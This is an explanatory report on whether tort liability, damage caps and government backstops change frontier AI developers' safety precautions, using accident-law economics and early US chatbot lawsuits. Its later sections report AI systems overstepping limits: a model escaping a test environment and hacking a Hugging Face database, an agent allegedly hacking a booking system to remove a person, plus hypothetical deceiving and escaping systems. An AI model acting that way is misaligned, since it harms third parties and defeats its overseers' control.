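# Whether Frontier AI Developers' Safety Decisions Respond to Liability Exposure

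## The dispute and the decisions it concerns

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A developer's liability exposure is the damages it could have to pay for harm caused by its models, weighted by how likely it is to have to pay them. Legal scholars, legislators and the companies themselves disagree about whether this exposure makes developers more careful. The disagreement is sharpest over proposals to limit what developers pay or to have the government cover the worst losses. Opponents argue that a company that pays less for harm will take less care. Supporters reply that liability has little effect on these companies anyway, because competition, mission, reputation and investors' money drive their decisions.

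### Torts, caps and backstops

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them for money, called damages. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. This duty does not depend on a contract, so a developer owes it to strangers as well as to customers. That matters because much of the feared harm from AI is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor used the product.

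The default rule is negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at a developer prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. A jury would have to decide whether the company's containment measures were reasonable, perhaps by comparing them with other developers' measures. If the jury found that they were, the company would owe nothing, regardless of how much damage the worm did.

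Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, the owner is liable no matter how good the cage was.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in which choices they affect. Weil points out that when someone driving an SUV runs a person over, a court applying negligence asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Economists distinguish care level (how cautiously someone drives each mile) from activity level (how many miles they drive). Negligence mainly affects care level, while strict liability affects both,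 since every extra mile adds to the driver's expected liability. For an AI developer, activity level includes how many models it trains and releases.

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a company must pay for one event. A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses above a set amount. If the limit is $10 billion and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the developer pays $10 billion with or without a backstop. Taxpayers cover the other $40 billion if there is a backstop, and victims go without it if there isn't. The standard precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of US nuclear power producers and required them to buy insurance up to the limit, while society carried the risk beyond it.

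A government could charge developers for a backstop, though. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a mandatory government program that would charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates, as estimated by surveys of experts. Such a fee would work much like a tax on risk, so the objection that a backstop makes developers less careful is much stronger against a free guarantee than against a well-priced one.

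As of early December 2026, ordinary US tort law applies to frontier developers, and no federal statute caps their liability. Courts have begun considering the first suits over general-purpose models, but many questions remain unsettled, including whether software counts as a "product" under the special rules for defective goods. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful, which would leave plaintiffs to prove negligence. Legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' exposure to liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a federal bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a California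 bill that offered a liability shield to developers that follow third-party standards.

### What developers decide, and what outsiders can see

Exposure can affect safety only by changing particular choices that people inside these companies make. Seven of them matter most for this question.

| Decision | What more care would look like | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Running every planned test for dangerous capabilities, on the version that customers will get | Whatever the developer publishes, plus leaks |
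| Release timing | Holding back a finished model until the safety work catches up | The release date, but rarely the date on which the model was ready |
| Safeguards against misuse | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests; monitoring for illicit use | A good deal: anyone with access can try to get around the refusals, though monitoring stays out of sight |
| Security | Protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves | Little, until a breach becomes public |
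| Safety research | Giving staff and computing power to the problem of controlling more capable systems | Papers and staff departures, but seldom the budget |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Restricting what a new model may do inside the company | Almost nothing, unless the developer discloses it or an incident spills out |
| Whether to train a model at all | Not starting the training run | Almost nothing: a model that nobody trained leaves no trace |

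According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), AI development is so opaque that policymakers and researchers find it difficult or impossible to verify developers' safety claims. Journalists have provided some of the missing information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future superhuman systems under control.

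Governments have begun to demand more openness. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they have in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

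Opacity makes negligence suits harder to win because the plaintiff has to show what the company failed to do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group with a model bill for strict liability, calls this an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. Opacity also limits what researchers can learn about deterrence, meaning the extra precautions companies take because they might have to pay damages. A researcher can compare the date of a new safeguard or a delayed launch with the date of a lawsuit, but won't hear about a training run that a company's lawyers talked it out of.

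Current law also affects some of the seven decisions more than others. A court hearing a negligence case can examine tests and safeguards in detail, but it will probably not ask whether the company should have trained the model at all. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that products liability, the rules for defective goods, does not cover some activities well, including internal use. That is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers to build on the more general law of negligence.

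### Who thinks liability works, and who doubts it

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the fullest case for liability. Its argument starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil used OpenAI as an example, saying that the price a customer pays for its product does not reflect the risk to everybody else. If the developer must pay for that harm, the people who know most about the model have a reason to look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Weil wants strict liability because a negligence rule requires only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough for very capable AI.

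Weil does not think existing tort law can deter catastrophes, because a company that a judgment would bankrupt has no financial reason to care whether the damage is twice as large. Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses through punitive damages, which are damages beyond compensation. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would therefore let each of the 100 plaintiffs collect a further $20 million in punitive damages.

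This would require courts to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the compensation. The scheme also requires near misses to be common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss; with only 10, they probably could not motivate developers to address the most extreme risks. Weil opposes a Price-Anderson cap for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. If liability is meant to prevent catastrophe, developers must also bear the risk of very large losses.

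Cristian Trout also supports liability, and works for a company that insures AI risks (the research came before the job, and the company did not fund it). Trout used to think developers' inability to pay was the main problem with their incentives, and reports being surprised to conclude otherwise. In a 2025 article, Trout considers whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's intuition is that they would not. The article puts more weight on the race for market share, the fact that competitors benefit from safety research they did not fund, the temptation to free-ride on the industry's shared reputation, and founders' overconfidence.

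The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because it changes how much cash a company holds but not the legal rule. A company that could already raise $20 billion to pay a judgment gains almost no new exposure from the reserve, so even a strong believer in deterrence would expect it to behave as before. Trout still sees a role for liability. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues for clearer assignment of liability, sees advantages in a no-fault rule for catastrophes, and wants developers to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer that would police their safety practices.

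The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects mainly to suits over what customers do with a model. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will become as basic a service as the telephone. Courts usually ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but this test helps little when the product is intelligence, because almost any human misdeed is then foreseeable. Ball would protect developers from these suits if a government-licensed private body certified their safety practices. The proposal leaves other liability in place. Ball agrees, for example, that OpenAI should face suit if a model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding strangers.

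Ball's claims about liability appear to conflict. The 2025 framework warns that a single bad ruling could knock the American AI industry off course, which assumes that liability strongly affects developers' decisions. But *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs. Both claims can be true, since fear of ordinary lawsuits could slow releases and make chatbots more guarded without adding any precautions against a disaster.

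Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff base their doubts about liability on the record of cyber insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) argues that greater liability would lead companies to buy coverage, leaving insurers to decide which safeguards count. Cyber insurers have already tried to judge safeguards, but they lacked data on attacks, relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and based most premiums on a client's revenue or sector, so better security earned little discount. They did help clients limit their legal liability, for instance by bringing in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for many AI risks, though not for visible and frequent ones such as self-driving car crashes. How far this applies to the largest developers depends on how much insurance they can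 get. Trout notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough, and a company that carries its own risk must pay damages itself.

### Three questions in one

The case for a proposed liability cap depends on whether the cap would change how much care developers take, but people on both sides often argue about whether developers take enough care now. Trout's examples of rushed testing are evidence about the current level of care, as is a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, in which 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither shows what the same companies would have done with twice or half the liability exposure.

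The marginal response is the change in precaution when liability exposure changes, and it can be large or small at any level of care. A reckless company might still fear lawsuits, in which case a cap on liability would make it more reckless. A company that tests thoroughly because its founders fear disaster might test just as thoroughly under a cap. Evidence of how careful developers are, or of their other reasons for being careful, therefore does not establish whether a cap would make them less careful.

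Developers may also respond differently to liability for everyday harm and for catastrophic harm. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and Trout expects competition to push developers to fix such faults even without lawsuits. But customers can hardly see a tail risk, meaning a small chance of an enormous loss, and reducing it wins little business. A cap as high as the $10 billion in the earlier example would limit payment only for the largest losses, so opponents of such a cap need evidence that developers respond to the prospect of paying for catastrophes. A company that adds parental controls after a family sues has responded to liability, but the cap would not have limited what it owed in that case.

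## How a liability cap changes the care a firm chooses

Most economic work on liability and safety assumes that a firm chooses the level of precaution that minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the damages it may have to pay after an accident. A liability cap lowers the damages the firm may have to pay but not the cost of precautions.

The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell, who developed much of this theory, gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). An accident would cause harm of 100 and has a 15 percent chance of happening if the firm takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. A firm that must pay for the harm will choose moderate care, because spending 3 cuts its expected damages from 15 to 10. It won't choose high care, because spending another 3 would cut them by only 2. Shavell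 treats moderate care as best for society too, even though accidents still happen, because preventing more of them would cost more than the harm avoided.

In symbols, the firm chooses its spending on precaution, x, to minimize

x + q · p(x) · D

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. D is the damages the firm would pay if it were liable, and q is the chance that it has to pay them after an accident it caused (less than one, since some harms are hard to trace and some victims never sue). Multiplied together, these terms give the firm's expected liability. The firm keeps spending as long as another dollar of precaution lowers its expected liability by more than a dollar, and stops when

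−p′(x) · q · D = 1

The term −p′(x) is the fall in the probability of an accident from spending one more dollar on care. Under a cap, D is either the harm or the cap, whichever is smaller. When the cap is below the harm, D is smaller than it would be without the cap, so the firm spends less on care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, therefore concludes that ceilings on damages lead to too little care and too much of the risky activity.

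### A $10 billion cap on a $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident doing $100 billion of harm. Without precautions, the probability of the accident is 2 percent, and each $100 million spent on precautions removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The probability is therefore p(x) = 2% · e^(−x/100), where x is spending on precautions in millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative.

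Under strict liability with no cap, a developer that is certain to pay for any accident it causes (q = 1) spends about $300 million on precautions, which lowers the risk from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. The first $100 million lowers the risk to 0.74 percent and saves the developer almost $1.3 billion in expected damages. The third $100 million saves about $170 million. The developer stops there because a fourth $100 million would save only $63 million, less than it costs.

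If damages are capped at $10 billion, each precaution works as well as before but is worth a tenth as much to the developer. The developer stops spending at about $69 million, which leaves a risk of 1 percent, ten times higher than without the cap. It saves $230 million on precautions, while the expected harm to everyone else rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

If there is no cap but the developer has only a 30 percent chance of being held liable (q = 0.3), it spends about $179 million and the risk is 0.33 percent. With both the cap and the 30 percent chance, it spends nothing. It acts as if it had $3 billion at stake (the cap times 0.3), and on these numbers the first dollar of precaution is worth spending only if the stake exceeds $5 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, prove more generally that when precautions only make accidents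 less likely, a cap and a chance of escaping liability together reduce care by more than either does alone.

A cap also prevents courts from using the usual remedy for a low q. Shavell shows that if a firm pays for only some of the harm it causes, courts can restore its incentives by multiplying damages by 1/q. In this example they would have to award $333 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion cap and which few firms could pay.

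### When a cap changes nothing

A cap has no effect if it is higher than what the firm could pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If the developer in the example could raise only $8 billion, it would spend about $47 million on precautions with or without a $10 billion cap. A developer that counts on a government bailout may also behave as though its losses were already capped, and Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry.

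A cap also changes nothing if it exceeds any loss the firm thinks possible. A developer whose executives think the worst accident would cost $5 billion will ignore a $10 billion cap, even if they badly underestimate the danger. However, a cap can matter a great deal if the firm thinks losses above it are possible but rare. Suppose nine accidents in ten would do $5 billion of harm and the tenth would do $100 billion. Although a $10 billion cap doesn't change liability for the nine smaller accidents, it cuts average liability per accident from $14.5 billion to $5.5 billion. With the same risk formula and q = 1, spending on precautions falls from about $106 million to $10 million.

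A cap also has no effect if exposure was already too low to influence precautions. In the $100 billion example, a developer with less than a 5 percent chance of being held liable spends nothing on precautions even without a cap. For some harms the chance may be close to zero. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections, which are unlikely to lead to a liability claim. The argument that caps are harmless because liability hardly affects developers holds only if exposure is about this weak. If exposure is merely weaker than it should be, a cap can still add risk. With q at 0.3, the $10 billion cap adds 1.7 percentage points to the risk, compared with 0.9 points when q is 1.

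Finally, a firm may only be able to adjust its precautions in large steps. In Shavell's example with three levels of care, a cap of 70 on a harm of 100 changes nothing, because moderate care still reduces the firm's expected liability by 3.5 and costs 3. The firm gives up moderate care only if the cap is below 60. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to run a whole testing program, rather than how many extra hours to test, might keep the program until the cap is low enough to make it drop the program altogether.

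### Precautions that limit the damage

The precautions discussed so far make accidents less likely. Others make accidents less harmful, such as a system that quickly shuts down a model that starts causing harm. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) finds that with precautions of this second kind, a firm whose liability is capped either takes full care, and keeps the harm below the cap, or takes none. Reducing the harm saves the firm nothing if the harm still exceeds the cap.

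Suppose an accident has a fixed 1 percent probability, and a $100 million shutdown system would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $5 billion. Without a cap, the system saves the developer $950 million in expected damages. With a $10 billion cap, it saves only $50 million, so the developer doesn't build it. The cap would have to be at least $15 billion, three times the harm remaining with the system in place, for the system to be worth building.

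Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a firm that gives up on limiting the damage may spend more than the ideal amount on preventing accidents, because each accident costs it the full cap. A developer under a cap might therefore test heavily before release but prepare little for containing a model that got past the tests.

### Why negligence responds differently

Developers mostly face negligence rather than strict liability. Even products liability, which courts adopted as a strict rule, has moved toward negligence. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a plaintiff who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

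Suppose courts applying negligence expect the developer in the $100 billion example to spend $300 million on precautions. If it complies, it owes no damages and its total cost is $300 million. If it spends slightly less, expected damages raise its total cost to about $400 million. Because of this jump, a cap affects care less than it does under strict liability. With a $50 billion cap, spending less than courts expect would still bring the developer's total cost to at least $330 million, so it continues to comply.

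In this example, the developer stops complying when the cap falls below about $37 billion, because falling short then costs less than complying. At that point, its spending drops from $300 million to $200 million. With a $10 billion cap, it spends $69 million, the same as it would under strict liability. Shavell proves that firms with limited assets follow the same pattern. They comply until their assets fall below some level, which is less than the harm they could cause, and below that level they behave as they would under strict liability.

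The response to a cap also depends on how much care courts require. Weil objects that negligence requires only well-established precautions, which might cost much less than $300 million, so the table includes a lower standard of $100 million. Each cell gives the developer's spending on precautions, with the remaining risk in brackets. In the negligence columns, the chance of being held liable applies to a developer that fell short of the standard.

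| Chance of being held liable | Cap | Strict liability | Negligence, $300 million standard | Negligence, $100 million standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $300 million (0.1%) | $300 million (0.1%) | $100 million (0.74%) |
| 100% | $50 billion | $230 million (0.2%) | $300 million (0.1%) | $100 million (0.74%) |
| 100% | $10 billion | $69 million (1%) | $69 million (1%) | $100 million (0.74%) |
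| 30% | None | $179 million (0.33%) | $179 million (0.33%) | $100 million (0.74%) |
| 30% | $10 billion | Nothing (2%) | Nothing (2%) | Nothing (2%) |

If courts require only $100 million of precautions and always catch a developer that falls short, a $10 billion cap has no effect on care. This is the best case for supporters of a cap, but it holds because the law requires so little. Even without the cap, the developer would run seven times the risk it would run under uncapped strict liability. The result also depends on fairly reliable enforcement. If a careless developer has only a 30 percent chance of being held liable, any cap below about $17 billion makes it cheaper to ignore even this low standard than to meet it.

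The table assumes that everyone knows the standard of care, but nobody knows it for frontier AI because courts have decided so few cases. Shavell shows that when courts may misjudge a firm's care, and their errors are not too widely spread, the firm tends to do more than the law requires to leave a safety margin. The size of that margin depends on the damages the firm fears, so a cap would reduce care gradually, as it does under strict liability, rather than having no effect until it falls below a threshold. Shavell also notes that under an uncertain standard, damages equal to the harm can produce too much care and lower damages might produce the right level, so some of that reduction could be desirable.

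A causation test can remove the jump in expected damages. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that a negligent firm can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken proper care. If courts apply that test, the firm pays only for the additional accidents that its carelessness caused, so falling slightly short of the standard adds only slightly to its expected damages. In the $300 million case, any cap below the full harm then reduces care just as it would under strict liability. Shavell doubts that courts usually have the information to make this comparison. In an AI case, a jury would have to decide whether a test the developer skipped would have revealed the problem.

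### How many models to release

The variable x describes how carefully a developer releases a model. Whether to release one at all is a separate choice, called the activity level. Negligence gives a developer almost no reason to limit its activity, because a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that remains. Shavell first derived this result in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In principle, courts could require a reasonable number of releases as well as reasonable testing. Shavell suggests that they don't because they would struggle to determine the right level.

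In the uncapped example with q = 1, each release costs the developer about $400 million under strict liability ($300 million in precautions and $100 million in expected damages), but only $300 million under negligence with the $300 million standard. A release worth $350 million to the developer and its customers would go ahead under negligence, even though its total cost, including the expected harm to other people, exceeds the benefit. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the activity remains when everyone is careful. Shavell thinks it matters little for mowing a lawn and a good deal for blasting. Frontier AI would resemble blasting if the best available precautions still left a real chance of catastrophe.

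A cap makes this problem much worse under strict liability. With the $10 billion cap, each release costs the developer about $169 million, while its precautions and the expected harm together cost society $1.07 billion. Releases worth $200 million would go ahead, so the cap would increase the number of releases, and each would also be more dangerous. Under negligence, a cap high enough that the developer still meets the standard doesn't affect the number of releases either, because a developer that complies already pays nothing for the remaining risk.

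Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring an activity to be uncommon is a mistake. Training frontier AI models might meet that requirement because only a few companies do it, but using those models is becoming ordinary.

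### What the model assumes

In the model, managers maximize expected profit, so they treat a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 the same as a certain bill for $10,000. A manager who dislikes risk would work harder to avoid the first. A cap removes the losses this manager fears most, so it could reduce care by more than the model predicts. But Shavell also finds that when firms dislike risk and cannot insure against it, the best level of damages is somewhat less than the harm. This is a reasonable argument for some limit on liability, because the largest developers cannot buy enough insurance, though it doesn't justify any particular number.

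The model also assumes that managers know p, the probability of an accident, and how much each precaution reduces it. Frontier developers have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate either. Trout cites psychological research showing that people tend to round very small probabilities to zero or give them far too much weight. Executives who round the risk to zero won't spend anything to avoid damages, capped or not, while those who exaggerate it will respond more strongly than the model predicts.

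Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to more than the amount they expect to pay. In *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020), participants invested in preventing accidents that would cost them the same amount either as a fine or as damages. The standard model predicts no difference, but participants took less care when they faced fines than when they faced damages, if the fines went to a good cause. In *Laws and Norms*, participants could benefit themselves at the risk of harming strangers. Liability rules made them behave more considerately even when enforcement was too weak for the money alone to deter them, and strict liability appeared to have a larger effect than negligence. Pannequin and Ropaul (2015) also found that the two rules did not deter equally, contrary to the standard model's prediction.

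These results suggest that a cap might reduce care less than the calculations above imply, because it leaves the legal duty in place and lowers only the payment. But the participants were individuals making decisions for themselves. A large company has lawyers and finance staff who estimate its exposure, and its executives may never meet anyone it harms, so the model may describe a company better than it describes students in a laboratory.

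Finally, the model assumes that a developer takes care only to avoid damages. Adding other reasons for care changes the size of the response to a cap but does not necessarily eliminate it. If an accident would also cost the developer $20 billion in lost business, it would spend about $318 million on precautions without the $10 billion cap and $179 million with it. Competition can reduce care by making precautions more expensive. If delays doubled the real cost of every precaution, the original developer, which faces no lost business, would buy $230 million worth without the cap and none with it.

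## Why a developer that causes harm may never be held liable

To win a negligence suit against a developer in an American court, an injured person has to prove five things: that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, that the breach and the harm were connected closely enough for the developer to be legally responsible (proximate cause), and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. The claim fails if any one of these is not proved, so these rules largely determine q, the chance of being held liable.

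### What a plaintiff has to prove

The general duty of care covers emotional harm and purely economic loss (lost money without any injury or property damage) only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer has no claim under existing negligence law, because the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Other torts cover some of these harms. Defamation law, for instance, protects reputation, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over its Bard chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault.

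Breach is hard to prove while the standard of care is unsettled. Courts give weight to industry standards, but Axios notes that norms for AI safety are still emerging. This lets developers argue that they took reasonable precautions, as they did in every suit Ramakrishnan found over a model's dangerous behavior. OpenAI told a California court that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health.

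Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's view that negligence law cannot reach dangers for which no precaution is known. Courts can find that releasing such a dangerous product was itself careless, as Pennsylvania's highest court has held for drugs. A jury is also unlikely to sympathize with a company that released a model whose behavior it could not predict. California has also barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

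To prove factual cause, the plaintiff must first show that the model contributed to the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Logs help when the developer runs the model on its own servers. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can modify the model and run it privately, and the developer will have no record of its use. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release, although a jury could treat that choice as negligent.

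The plaintiff must then meet the causation requirement described earlier by showing that the harm would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must prove that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes causation so hard to prove that developers should face strict liability.

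Both parts get harder when several companies are involved. A model maker, a cloud provider, a business that customized the model and the user who gave it a task may all have contributed, and each can blame the others. Even if the plaintiff wins, the court may divide the damages, which has the same effect on a developer's incentives as a lower q. Both parts are harder still when many interacting systems cause the harm. Suppose trading agents built on four developers' models react to one another and crash a market. Each developer might argue that the crash would have happened without its model, and most of the losses would be purely economic anyway.

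Proximate cause matters most when a criminal uses the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a company for someone else's misuse of its product only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' own warnings about misuse make that defense harder to use. But courts can apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would harm society.

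Finally, when a harm is spread across many victims in different states, each may lose too little to make suing worth the trouble. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

### How the steps multiply

Suppose a careless developer has harmed someone. To use invented numbers, say the victim has a 70 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model and suing, a 60 percent chance of proving carelessness if they sue, and a 70 percent chance of proving causation if they prove carelessness. Then q, the probability that the developer is held liable, is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.3. The victim is more likely than not to succeed at each step, but the developer still escapes liability about seven times in ten. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness and raise q to 0.49.

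Each figure is the chance of clearing a step after clearing the ones before it. The steps are connected because, according to Ramakrishnan, judges tend to accept weaker evidence of causation from a plaintiff who has strong evidence of carelessness. A flagrantly careless developer therefore faces a higher q than separate estimates of each step would give.

Most viable claims settle before judgment, but q also affects settlements. Ignoring legal costs, a plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning $10 million has reason to accept around $3 million. The developer pays something in most cases, but on average it pays much less than the harm it caused.

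The table applies the same method to four kinds of harm. All the percentages are invented. The evidence supports their rough order but not their exact size.

| Step | Chatbot user's suicide | User's cyberattack | Developer's own agent breaks into another company | Pandemic loosely traced to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim traces the harm to the model and sues | 90% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Victim proves carelessness | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
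| Victim proves that the carelessness caused the harm | 50% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Developer remains liable despite someone else's act | 80% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of being held liable (q) | 22% | 7% | 65% | 1% |

### Suicides, and what courts have ruled

When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the family can often find the conversations, so it is easy to identify the model but harder to agree on what caused the death. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. OpenAI relies on the same chat history in its defense. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

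*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the fullest early ruling on these questions. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had become attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and killed himself moments after a last exchange with it. His mother sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the suit, but she let most of it continue.

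Companies ordinarily have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's suicide. The judge nevertheless found that the defendants had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

In deciding whether the chatbot was a product, the judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which is why earlier suits over violent video games failed. But the mother also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects like these, reasoning that the defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

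The ruling also shows that a company further up the supply chain can be sued. The mother alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component.

None of this established that the chatbot caused the death, because at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would support a case. No jury tested those claims, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and four related ones. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but also thought such suits might eventually destroy the AI industry.

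Later rulings have been mostly procedural. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that this decision concerned the overlap with cases in state court. *Garcia* therefore remains the main guide to causation, and it does little more than let plaintiffs try to prove causation.

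Courts are also divided over whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court classified Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, while a California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. Google is contesting the point in a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the complaint is really about what the chatbot wrote, even though it is framed as an attack on Gemini's design.

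If courts decide that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, some claims could fail even if the plaintiff proves causation. The judge in *Garcia* declined to treat the answers as speech at that early stage of the case, noting that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

### Cyberattacks, runaway agents and pandemics

Liability is harder to establish for a user's cyberattack than in the suicide cases because a criminal deliberately did the damage. Investigators can sometimes identify the model used. Ramakrishnan cites a press report that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. But the victim must also show that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, or would have failed if the developer had installed reasonable safeguards. A skilled attacker might have succeeded anyway,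 perhaps with a rival's model.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The developer's knowledge matters here, but it would not under a rule that based liability only on whether the model had helped.

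Harm is much easier to attribute when the developer's own agent causes it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the test itself, so it could not blame a customer, a criminal user, or an outside business that had customized the model. Hugging Face's engineers published a technical timeline of the intrusion, and Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

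A plaintiff would still have to show that OpenAI's containment was unreasonable, but an escape is some evidence of that. Products liability probably would not apply, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model to whoever suffered the harm. Damages could be harder to establish than causation if the main loss was staff time spent investigating, which a court might treat as purely economic.

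The advantage disappears once a customer directs the agent. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person could blame the user, the company that built the agent or the developer of its model, but would have to show which of them had been careless.

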